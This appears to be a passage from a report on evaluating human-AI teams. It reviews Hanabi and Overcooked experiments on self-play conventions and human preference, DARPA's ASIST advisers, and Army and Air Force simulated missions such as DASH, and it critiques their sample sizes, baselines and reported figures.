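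The skill that wins a contest may not help a partner either. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, points out that well-known systems for chess, Go and poker assume pure competition with an opponent and little or no free collaboration with teammates. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can learn a strategy that is safe against any opponent. For example, if you choose rock, paper and scissors at random, each a third of the time, no opponent can beat you on average, so you don't need to know anything about the other player.

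There is no such guarantee with a partner. Suppose an F-22 and a Fury have to approach a target from opposite sides, without time to discuss who goes where. In self-play, the Fury's software always takes the left and its copy always takes the right, so they succeed every time. A human pilot who takes the left 80% of the time would succeed with the software in only 20% of missions. The other missions would fail though both flew well, because the software learned a habit that suited its copy. Experiments with cooperative games test how often this happens with real people.

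Even a team game may not test whether AI can work in a team with people. OpenAI Five, which Vinyals and colleagues mention, defeated a professional team at *Dota 2*, a game for two teams of five, under somewhat simplified rules. Its AI players had trained together, so the victory showed that they could coordinate with each other, but not that one of them could replace a member of the human team.

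The AlphaDogfight organisers could have learned more about teaming by running one more set of fights. Banger could have supervised Heron's program, with the power to change its tactics or take over, against Lockheed Martin's program. The organisers could then have compared the pair's results with those of Banger alone and Heron's program alone against the same opponent. If the pair had won less often than the program alone, the recordings might have shown whether Banger intervened too often, too late or for the wrong reasons.

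## Experiments in which people and AI play on the same side

In a cooperative game, the person and the AI share one score, so a strong player that confuses its partner loses points. Such games therefore test teaming more directly than the AlphaDogfight Trials did. They are also cheap to run because volunteers can play online. Much of the research uses Hanabi, a card game in which players do well only if they work out what their partners mean.

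### How Hanabi works

Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

- Hint: point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
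- Discard: throw a card away, which recovers a token.
- Play: put a card on the table. The team gains a point if the card is the next one in its stack, and otherwise loses one of its three lives.

The maximum score is 25. Players may not discuss the cards in any other way. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game: 8 from the original tokens, 17 from discards and 4 from completed stacks. Players can't learn the colour and number of all 25 cards they need from literal hints alone.

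Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. Imagine the table is empty and your partner tells you your middle card is red. Your partner would have little reason to tell you this unless you could play the card, so you play it, and it is a red 1. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason this way in their first game. Psychologists call this reasoning theory of mind, which means working out what other people believe and intend. Experienced players add conventions, or shared rules about what particular hints mean.

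### Private conventions

A program that learns Hanabi through self-play also develops conventions, but only its copies share them. This wouldn't matter in a purely competitive two-player game, where a program can look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Bard and colleagues explain that if two programs find different equilibria in such a game, each can play its half of its own equilibrium without losing anything. In Hanabi, strategies from different equilibria may not work together, much as two aircraft fail if both approach the target from the left.

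An equilibrium can also be bad for both players. If one player gives useless hints and the other ignores all hints, neither can improve the score alone, because the second player would ignore better hints and would gain nothing by following useless ones. A program can get stuck in this kind of equilibrium during training.

Bard and colleagues trained many separate copies of a program called ACHA. One copy learned to use colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another used them to show which card its partner should play. The researchers ran 1,000 games with each pairing of the ten best copies. Each copy scored 20 or more with itself, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some scored close to zero with every other copy. Teams of four had the same problem.

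The scoring rule made these results look worse. Teams lose lives when they misread hints, and Bard and colleagues gave zero to any team that lost all three, as the published rules require. Many other researchers count the cards the team played successfully before it failed. The choice matters little in self-play but considerably when the partners are unfamiliar, so it can change how serious a coordination problem appears.

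Separately trained programs sometimes learn nearly identical strategies, as Bard and colleagues found with copies of another program, Rainbow. Jeon and Kim (2023), in *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games*, trained 11 copies of Rainbow and found that most scored above 10 together, compared with about 20 in self-play. But one copy scored 19.58 with itself and failed with all the others. If the researchers had trained only three copies, they would have had a 73% chance of missing it (10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9).

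Jeon and Kim also gave the copies the same game positions and counted how often they chose different moves. The more often two copies chose differently, the worse they scored together, with a correlation of −0.978 (−1 is a perfect inverse linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship). Testers could use a similar check to detect a change in conventions after a software update, but it would not show how people would respond.

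A good score with other programs also does not guarantee a good score with people. The figures below come from earlier results surveyed in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021). SAD is another learned program, and SAD+AUX is a version that also learned to predict whether a card was playable.

| Program | With a copy of itself | With other AI partners | With people |
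|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | not reported |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The programs have almost the same self-play scores but score very differently with other partners. SAD+AUX scores within 1.4 points of Other-Play when paired with other AI programs, but 6.6 points below it when paired with people. Siu and colleagues warn that the researchers used different numbers of games and different partners, so small differences in the table mean little.

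### A learned partner that people disliked

Other-Play is a training method for zero-shot coordination, in which partners who have never met must play well together without agreeing on conventions first. It relies on the colours in the card game Hanabi being interchangeable. "A red hint means play your newest card" is an arbitrary code, since blue would do just as well. If training shuffles the colours for one partner, the code stops working, and the program has to learn signals that don't depend on specific colours.

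Siu and colleagues, who worked mostly at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with US Air Force funding, tested whether people would play better with Other-Play than with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. Each of 29 adults played three games with one partner and three with the other, without knowing which was which, and the researchers varied the order. Participants rated their partner on seven-point scales after each game and compared the two at the end.

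The researchers expected Other-Play to score higher and be more popular, but the scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 71% of the time). Participants strongly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which partner they preferred, trusted and understood, which understood them, and which was more reliable and better at the game. They were split on which caused more mental workload.

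Some people preferred the partner with which they scored much lower. One participant scored 70 out of a possible 75 over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another did the same after scoring 68 with Other-Play and 48 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally recognise familiar situations and act on them, which is hard to do with an unpredictable partner. In MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, Siu applies this to an AI that guides missile defence. Its users would be specialists with perhaps 25 years on ships, so a bias among experts could matter a great deal.

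The comments also show that a low workload rating can be misleading. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One, whose hints the program kept ignoring, said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A tester who saw only the rating might have counted it in the program's favour.

The experiment had only 29 people play six games each, so it could have missed a modest difference in score and doesn't show that the two partners were equally good. Scores also rose in the second set of games, probably because people were still learning. The evidence on preference is stronger because people's answers were consistent across questions. But the experiment compared one learned program with one rule-based program, so it doesn't show that people dislike learned partners in general.

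### Which measures predict preference

Developers can't ask people to rate an AI after each of the millions of games it plays in training. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looked for measures that a computer could calculate instead. The researchers had programs play Hanabi with one another, measured how each behaved, and chose eight to play with people, including one that moved at random.

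The analysis covered 241 participants, most of them from a research pool around MIT. Each played four games with one program and four with another, and the researchers discarded the first game with each as practice. Participants then answered questions about teamwork, understanding, trust and predictability, and the researchers summed the answers into a teamwork rating. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with this rating, with the random player excluded.

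| Measure of the program | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Score with the human participant | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with separately trained versions of itself | 0.23 |
| Score with unrelated programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of its actions | 0.30 |
| How closely its partner's next move depends on its own | 0.33 |
| How often it discards a card it knows it could play | −0.20 |
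| How often it plays a card it knows it could play | 0.17 |

The score that people achieved with a program poorly predicted how they would rate it. The human-AI score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation), and the best measure in the table accounted for about 11%. None of these measures could replace testing with human participants. The correlations are also based on only seven programs, so a different selection might have ranked the measures differently.

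People were quick to notice apparent blunders. Participants could press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the AI played a card, the information available to the AI had already shown that the card was unplayable. Siu and colleagues estimate that if a program discarded known playable cards one percentage point more often, its teamwork rating would fall by 9 points on a 35-point scale. But the rate ranged only from about zero to 0.5% among the seven programs, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

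Siu and colleagues suggest that developers either train an AI teammate to avoid good moves that look like mistakes or tell its partner about them in advance. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which observers thought was a mistake until they saw that it had helped to win the game. Avoiding such moves makes sense only if losing the partner's trust would hurt the team more than losing the moves. For a pilot and the Fury, a short briefing on the aircraft's odd but sound manoeuvres might be the better choice.

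In the 2025 experiment, people gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to learned programs that used a method called off-belief learning, so the earlier experiment doesn't show that people dislike all learned partners. They rated Other-Play and SmartBot about equally this time, perhaps because fewer participants were experienced players. They rated Other-Play poorly even though it had the best average score with unrelated programs.

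### A questionnaire for cooperation

Researchers can compare preferences across experiments only if the experiments measure the same thing. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two questionnaires with versions for human and AI partners in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), and tested them on 409 people in three studies. The participants were 94 students who played Hanabi, 182 people who checked facts with a chatbot, and 133 drivers of electric cars who rated a trip planner.

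The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperatively a person thinks a partner behaved in one task. It draws on Bradshaw and Johnson's work on interdependence, including observability and directability. One item is "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale measures the person's sense of being a team and their view of their own and the partner's contributions. The researchers did not use it for the trip planner, because a tool that just returns a route hardly acts as a teammate.

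The students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based program called Piers, and two with a version of Rainbow. On the six-point cooperativity scale, the average ratings were similar for the person (4.1) and Piers (3.7) and much lower for Rainbow (2.4).

Attig and colleagues expected Rainbow to do badly because it had trained only with Piers, so it had never needed to adapt to another partner. Rainbow was therefore a useful contrast for checking the scale, but it did not represent learned AI well. Before filling in the questionnaire, the students also found out whether they had played with a person or a program, which may have affected their answers.

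The 14 items in the final cooperativity scale gave consistent results, with an average reliability of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. The teaming questions about a person's own contribution were much less consistent, with a reliability between 0.37 and 0.50 in the Hanabi games. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Cooperativity ratings also correlated closely with how competent people thought their partner was, so the scale can't replace a measure of mission results.

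### Overcooked and search and rescue

Hanabi players take turns and have time to think. In the video game *Overcooked*, cooks share a cramped kitchen, where they prepare and deliver meals. They move at the same time, so a partner who plans well but stands in the way can ruin the work. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues used a simplified two-player version to compare programs trained through self-play with programs trained beside a model of a human player built from recordings of people playing.

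The self-play programs did very well with copies of themselves, but worse with the human model than the programs trained to play with it. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Siu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that AI that teams well with other AI may fail with people. The problem therefore isn't limited to games with hidden cards or restricted hints. The weaker result with real people also suggests that testing with a simulated partner can lead to overestimating the benefit of training for that partner.

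DARPA studied larger teams in a four-year programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), using *Minecraft*, a game in which players move around a world of blocks. Researchers ran the experiments at Arizona State University and collected data from 1,160 games, according to the university's own publication, ASU News (2024).

In the programme's third study, teams of three carried out an urban search and rescue mission. *TRIBE* (2026), which analyses the teams' communication, describes the set-up. Each team had an engineer, a medic and a transporter, so the players had to coordinate to rescue victims. Each team had two trials, with two minutes to plan and 15 to search in each, and its score depended on the number of rescues. Some teams had no adviser, some had a human adviser, and the rest had one of six AI advisers from different research groups.

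Comparing the AI adviser with a human one lets researchers test whether the AI's advice is as useful as a person's. If teams had done better with an AI adviser than with none, the improvement might have come from having any adviser at all. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* reports that the researchers registered the experiment's design in advance, which leaves less room to choose a convenient analysis later.

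The AI's role was narrower than in Hanabi or Overcooked. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes advisers that watched the team and sent messages through the game's chat. In another ASIST experiment, described in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, two AI advisers coached people on their teamwork. The advisers' designers did not let them tell players where to go or what to do, and gave them no mission information that the team hadn't already encountered.

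*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports some evidence that AI advisers improved team performance, but also negative effects from how they delivered advice and tried to motivate people. The researchers who profiled the players found that the advisers helped most in teams that started with less potential for the task and for teamwork. Strong teams may have had less to gain or found the messages distracting.

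ASIST aimed to develop AI that could infer what people knew and intended, but the advisers' success might not prove that they could do so. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that players and advisers could complete the tasks without such reasoning, and perhaps do best without it. An adviser that reminded everyone to share what they had found might help a team without understanding anyone in it. A better test would give teammates different information, so that the adviser could help only by working out who was missing what.

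ASIST didn't compare learned and rule-based players who shared the work, so it doesn't settle whether the gap between score and preference in Hanabi extends to larger teams. It does show that people can object to how an AI helps them even when the help has some effect. A count of rescued victims wouldn't measure those objections.

### Training AI for human partners

Developers have tried three main ways to make self-play programs better partners for people: using human data, varying the training partners, and limiting private conventions.

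Human data can be surprisingly cheap. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, describes Cyclone, a program that won a Hanabi challenge at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. It judges each possible move by 12 factors, such as whether the move plays a playable card or discards one that the team no longer needs:

Value of a move = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p₁₂w₁₂

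Here each p is usually the probability that the move has a particular effect, and each w is the weight the program gives that effect. Suppose a successful play has a weight of 1 and a safe discard a weight of 0.1. Playing a card that has a 50% chance of being playable then scores 0.5, while a certainly safe discard scores 0.1, so the program risks playing the card.

Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and adjusted the weights until a version of the program matched his move 64.2% of the time. He then trained another version to score highly with this imitation as its partner, and it learned to complement a person's style rather than copy it.

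In the challenge, 21 people played two games with each of seven programs that were new to them. Cyclone averaged 16.5, 4 points more than an off-belief program that Kantack describes as the previous leader with human partners. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website average about 17. The result is promising for so little data, but each program played only 42 games, and the website's players were a different group. A model based on one person's decisions may also work poorly with people who play differently.

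These figures also allow a rough estimate of synergy. Nobody plays Hanabi alone, so the mixed pair has to be compared with other pairs. Two people average about 17, two copies of Other-Play average 24.1, and a person with Other-Play averages 15.8. The mixed pair therefore scores about eight points lower than two copies of Other-Play and no higher than two people. Because the scores come from different experiments, only the eight-point difference is large enough to mean much. It is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that adding a person tends to reduce performance where the AI is better.

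Training with varied partners is meant to keep a program from depending on one partner's habits. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained versions of Rainbow with rule-based partners modelled on human play. Most versions learned to play well only with partners they had met in training, but training with one of the partners led to a much more general strategy. The choice of partners may therefore matter as well as their number.

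In Overcooked, fictitious co-play trains a program with a range of self-play partners, including unskilled versions from early in their own training. Siu and colleagues note that programs trained this way worked well with people, and that a Hanabi program called Any-Play uses similar training. Any-Play did well with unrelated programs, but people rated it poorly. Even a wide range of AI partners may not do something that people do, such as expect a hint to have an obvious purpose.

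Off-belief learning limits private conventions more directly than Other-Play does. At the first level, the program acts only on what the cards and hints literally reveal and infers nothing from its partner's choices. At each higher level, it assumes that its partner plays at the level below and responds accordingly. The program can build up useful signals this way, all based on meanings that a newcomer could work out.

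Siu and colleagues tested off-belief programs at levels one, two and four, and people gave them some of the best ratings. The level-four program averaged 24.2 with a copy of itself, the best of the eight programs, so limiting private conventions didn't weaken its self-play. But it averaged 13.5 with unrelated programs, compared with 16.4 for Other-Play. If developers had chosen a partner for people by scores with unrelated programs, they would have rejected one of the better-liked programs.

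None of these remedies is clearly best with people. In Kantack's experiment, an off-belief program scored well below Cyclone, while players in the experiment by Siu and colleagues ranked off-belief programs near the top in preference. But the two experiments used different players and possibly different versions. A direct comparison would have the same people play with all the leading programs and measure both score and preference.

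### From card players to military crews

The people in these experiments differ from military crews. Attig's Hanabi players were students, and most participants in the 2025 experiment came from the general public around MIT. Military operators have passed selection and training, and may have orders to use an AI even if they dislike it. If they resemble the experienced Hanabi players, they may also be less patient with an AI that departs from their usual practices.

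The sessions were short. Siu's 2021 participants played three scored games with each partner, and an ASIST team had about half an hour of missions. Siu and colleagues point out that human Hanabi players commonly agree on conventions before a game and review it afterwards, but people couldn't do either with these programs. An F-22 squadron also briefs before a flight and debriefs after it. Pilots might therefore learn to work with a stable version of the Fury's software that they would have disliked on the first day, though an update could mean they have to get to know it again. Researchers have used a simulated surveillance task to study the effects of getting to know an AI teammate.

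The low stakes of the Hanabi experiment also limit how far its results apply to combat. A player who stopped cooperating with Other-Play lost some points and, at most, a chance at a $50 gift card, while a pilot who gives up on the Fury may lose its protection and still have to keep clear of it. A card game can't show whether that danger would make the pilot try harder to understand the aircraft or send it home sooner.

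A Hanabi pair also differs from an F-22 pilot and a Fury in how long the team lasts and whether members could do each other's jobs, two of the characteristics Hughes and Habli use to classify teams. The Hanabi pair is temporary and its members have interchangeable roles, while the pilot and aircraft have different roles and might fly together for months. The pilot and aircraft can also exchange more than a few hints, since the aircraft can display its route and the pilot can ask for another. Hanabi probably overstates how often the pilot and aircraft would misunderstand each other, and it leaves out failures that occur when a display is cluttered or a radio link drops.

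For these reasons, testers shouldn't expect a military crew to reproduce the scores or preferences in Hanabi. But Hanabi and Overcooked provide counterexamples to the claim that software which works well with copies of itself will also work well with pilots, so a contractor who makes that claim needs evidence from pilots. Testers could get this evidence by recruiting pilots who had no part in developing the software, letting them brief and debrief as usual, and recording mission results and willingness to use the aircraft over several weeks.

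## Simulated missions with military operators

In a simulated mission, researchers can give trained operators a military task, an AI to work with and an enemy to fight, and can repeat a dangerous situation as often as they need without risking an aircraft. How much they learn depends on the number of crews, the comparison they choose, how hard the enemy tries, and how much the operators improve through practice alone. Researchers also need to include missions in which the AI goes wrong.

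### When the AI is part of the team

For most computer-generated forces in military simulations, it hardly matters how the software reaches its decisions. A simulated tanker only has to turn up on time, and a simulated enemy fighter only has to be dangerous. If a computer-generated Fury always flew straight to its search area, an F-22 pilot could still use it to practise giving directives. But testers couldn't use it to evaluate the pilot and the Fury as a team, because the real software sometimes takes detours and they need to know what the pilot does when that happens.

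Live, virtual and constructive simulation therefore has to change in several ways when the AI is a team member:

- The simulation has to run the AI that the force will field, with the same memory and connected tools, instead of a script that imitates it.
- The AI has to get its information through simulated sensors, with noise and gaps.
- The operator's directives have to change what the AI does, so testers can't use a recording of an earlier mission.
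- Testers need to be able to delay or cut the messages between operator and AI.
- One log, on one clock, has to record what the AI detected, what it displayed and what the operator did. Without it, testers can't tell whether a pilot ignored a warning or never received it.
- An AI with a memory has to start each mission from a known state, unless the testers are studying how the memory changes it.

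These changes slow testing. A constructive simulation with no people in it can run thousands of missions overnight, but once a person joins, every mission runs at human speed.

A simulator also needs to reflect how military teams are organized and communicate. The American company Sonalysts asked people with command-and-control experience what a research simulator for human-AI teams should include. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* reports that respondents wanted "teams of teams" in which people answer to more than one superior, and wanted players to communicate by voice, by text and face to face. If a simulator offered only text chat, testers would not see that an AI that reads only text misses what officers agree in person.

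Researchers sometimes use computer programs in place of human teammates. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a simulation in which the participant commands a mission to protect a political convoy in hostile territory. Three simulated operators control three drones that scan for missiles. The commander watches several large displays, judges how well each operator is making decisions, and gives orders from a tabletop screen. Every participant gets the same three teammates, so researchers can compare participants fairly, but the results also depend on how the researchers scripted those teammates.

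The US Army Research Laboratory is adding AI to the simulation itself. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* reports that in March the laboratory agreed with Greystones Group to develop its Live, Virtual and Constructive Toolkit. They plan to build a shared data layer that connects simulations, sensors and mission systems, and to add AI assistants that take instructions in ordinary language. The data layer could make it much easier to keep a common log. Testers would also have to hold the assistants constant during a trial.

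Even with a very good simulator, people may not treat a virtual robot as they would a real one. Researchers are still studying this question, and *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), partly funded by the US Army, is one example.

### Thirteen soldiers and a robotic formation

Military Times describes an Army Research Laboratory study, dated 30 September 2026, in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed air-ground formation during a two-week simulation. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft from Future Vertical Lift, the Army's programme for new helicopters and similar aircraft. It also had launched effects, which are small drones that a larger vehicle or aircraft releases to scout, jam or attack. People controlled the opposing force.

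The soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions became more complex. Military Times takes this to mean that air-ground teaming was feasible in these conditions and did not put an unsustainable mental burden on the soldiers.

The human opponents are a strength because they change their tactics when something stops working. Soldiers who face a scripted enemy can learn the script, and may then seem to be getting better at working with robots. But human opponents also learn over the two weeks, so the formation's results could stay flat even if it improved a good deal. A fresh opposing team near the end would help researchers see how much the soldiers had improved.

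Thirteen soldiers is a small sample, and if they all worked in one formation, the researchers observed only one team. Another team might have coordinated badly, and more missions with the first would not reveal that. Military Times also mentions no comparison group, such as soldiers who drove the same vehicles by remote control. The study therefore supports the claim that soldiers can run such a formation, but not that its autonomy made them more effective.

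The workload result is the hardest to interpret. If the missions grew more complex over the fortnight, practice could have offset the extra effort. For example, soldiers might rate their workload at 50 out of 100 on an easy mission on the first day, and at 50 again on a hard mission on the last day. If the researchers then repeated the easy mission and soldiers rated it at 35, that would suggest practice had lowered the workload by 15 points and complexity had raised it by the same amount. New soldiers sent straight into the hard mission would then report about 65, which is closer to what an army should expect when it replaces casualties.

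Self-reported workload can also stay level because people drop tasks. A soldier who stops checking one robot's camera has less to do and may not mention it. A second task or a log of where soldiers directed their attention would help detect this. The laboratory has combined measures before. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) assessed both the crews' performance and the trust within their teams.

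In a companion study of autonomous reconnaissance and screening (watching for the enemy ahead of a force or on its flanks), the laboratory listed topics that still need research, including trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load. So it does not treat the workload question as settled after one simulation. Military Times adds that the listed topics matter most when an enemy degrades or cuts communications.

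The number of vehicles per soldier also matters. In an analysis that Military Times discusses, two retired Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, argue that a brigade can't use autonomy on a large scale if each uncrewed vehicle needs a soldier to control it continuously. They expect soldiers to progress from operating single machines to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations. The simulated formation had more soldiers than vehicles, not counting the launched effects, so its stable workload is weak evidence about the workload of one soldier supervising ten vehicles.

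### Faster plans in the first DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run a longer series of experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each experiment, software teams spend about two weeks building AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The 805th Combat Training Squadron hosts the experiments in Las Vegas.

The squadron held DASH 1 in April 2025 with the Air Force Research Laboratory and other partners, according to the laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). ExecutiveGov reports that battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, which gave the Air Force a baseline for measuring the AI's effect. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports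 that the Air Force later claimed AI had sped up planning sevenfold without making more mistakes than people made alone.

Crews did the unaided runs first, so some of the sevenfold gain may have come from practice. If people take 20% less time on a second attempt with any tools, the AI itself made crews 5.6 times faster. Practice alone is very unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, so the AI probably helped a lot. The Air Force could easily separate the two effects by having half the crews start with the AI.

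In DASH 2, held in summer 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon system for a target. Six companies and a team from the squadron watched crews work unaided, then built their tools. Henley writes in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared people with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle-management programme, said people produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI produced 10 in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the AI was about 400 times faster per option.

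This figure leaves out the time people need to check the AI's options. If each check takes a minute, the 10 AI options take 10 minutes and 8 seconds in total, or about 61 seconds each. The people's three options took 320 seconds each, which we can assume included checking. The AI's advantage per option then falls from 400-fold to about fivefold. This is still a large gain, but an even faster AI would barely increase it, because nearly all the remaining time is spent on checking.

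Claude said that not all of the AI's options were viable and that the errors were subtle. He gave the example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the AI might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a plan looks complete and uses real equipment, so an operator has to know the weapon and remember the forecast to spot the error.

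Henley nevertheless reports that the software's accuracy was on par with people's, and Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop the same. The two accounts are compatible if people also made many errors, but neither includes the human error rate. Ohlund said a single fix to one company's tool would have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%.

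Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At a minute each, an operator would need five hours to check the options for one problem. Ohlund said the machines could rank their recommendations by how well they fit the commander's intent, so an operator might look only at the top few. Ranking quality would then matter much more than the number of options. A useful test would record how often the top three included a valid plan, and whether operators picked it.

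### What 97% against 48% means

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, the Air Force gave AI tools and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain the broader task of producing whole courses of action, which are sequences of actions that achieve a commander's goal. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. The table combines the published results of DASH 2 and DASH 3.

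| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Produce whole courses of action |
| People's speed | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| AI's speed | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute |
| People's valid options | No figure published | 48% |
| AI's valid options | Said to be on par with people's | 97% for the best tool |

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the DASH 3 figures, but the speeds don't quite fit together. Ohlund said that AI was up to 90% faster and took less than a minute, but a 90% cut from 19 minutes leaves almost two minutes.

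The gap in validity is more striking, but the 97% is the score of the best of the competing tools, so luck may have inflated it. If seven tools were each right 85% of the time in the long run, and evaluators scored 60 options from each, the best would score about 91% through luck alone. Luck of this size can't explain a 49-point lead over people, but the average tool may have scored well below 97%.

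Operators and AI received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the winning tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. On a real operation, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever the information changed, so the time it takes should count towards the AI's planning time.

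The human participants worked under poor conditions. The Air Force wanted them under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the scenario also covered other domains. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare. They also used unclassified imitations of the networks and data they knew, because getting outside software approved for classified systems can take months. The 48% is a fair measure of how these people coped with an unfamiliar problem, and such problems do arise in war. But it probably understates how well an experienced staff would plan a familiar mission.

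The Air Force compared people working without AI to AI working without people, so neither figure describes a human-AI team. To show synergy, a team would have to produce valid options more than 97% of the time. It is unclear whether people would raise or lower the best tool's score. A planner who knows about a local hazard might reject the few bad options, but a hurried planner might reject good options that look strange. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. If planners mostly edit the AI's drafts, the Air Force should measure whether the edited plans are valid and how long planners take to produce them.

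Some of the hardest conditions were also missing or simplified. The simulator could not fully represent weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, so staff manually announced effects such as an airfield closure. Henley also does not mention a human-controlled enemy in DASH 2 or DASH 3. A plan that evaluators judge valid on paper may fail against an opponent who expects it. Evaluators could test for this by having people play out a sample of the AI and human plans against the same opposing team.

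Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

### Joining the tools together

Good results on one step may not carry over to all 13. If the AI does each step correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 67% of plans (0.97¹³) would contain no errors. Operators might catch some of these errors, but an early one is hard to see in a finished plan. For example, if the AI mistakes a decoy for a missile launcher in the first step, it may do every later step correctly, leaving no other errors for operators to notice.

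The Air Force began to chain AI tools in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one tool identified and categorised possible objects, another matched them with available forces and weapons, and a third generated courses of action. Different companies built the tools for each chain, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Members of the US Space Force joined the crews.

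Ohlund said that early trends showed much faster decisions, but the Air Force was still analysing the data. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six. By then the team also had another week's experience of the scenario. One crew's impression also can't show how often the chained tools passed an error along. To find out, testers could plant an error in the first tool's output and see which later tool or person caught it.

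The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) describes a crew of Air Force and Space Force members under a Space Force leader. Veteran operators wrote the scenarios, in which the rules of engagement changed during the mission. The crew completed baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools. Software calculated measures for each trial immediately.

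Companies and operators could see these measures immediately and respond to them. This is ideal for developers, and the series is largely meant to develop tools quickly. But when both the tools and the crew change between trials, later results apply to a different test article from earlier ones. A separate set of trials with frozen software and new crews would give the Air Force a much better idea of what it would be fielding.

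### Who measured what, and where the figures come from

The 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform in military jobs, collected data on operators' performance, workload and teaming in DASH 2. It also analysed workload in the July 2026 experiment. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in that experiment, told Henley that a well-designed human-machine team "can effectively free up an operator's cognitive resources". She may well be right, but Henley's articles give no workload scores and don't explain how the researchers measured workload.

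The published DASH figures come from interviews and public-affairs articles, and the Air Force does not appear to have released a technical paper on them. Henley works in public affairs for the wing that includes the host squadron. Her articles omit the number of crews, how much their results varied, who decided which options were valid, and whether the judges knew which options came from AI. Knowing this could have biased the judges for or against the AI.

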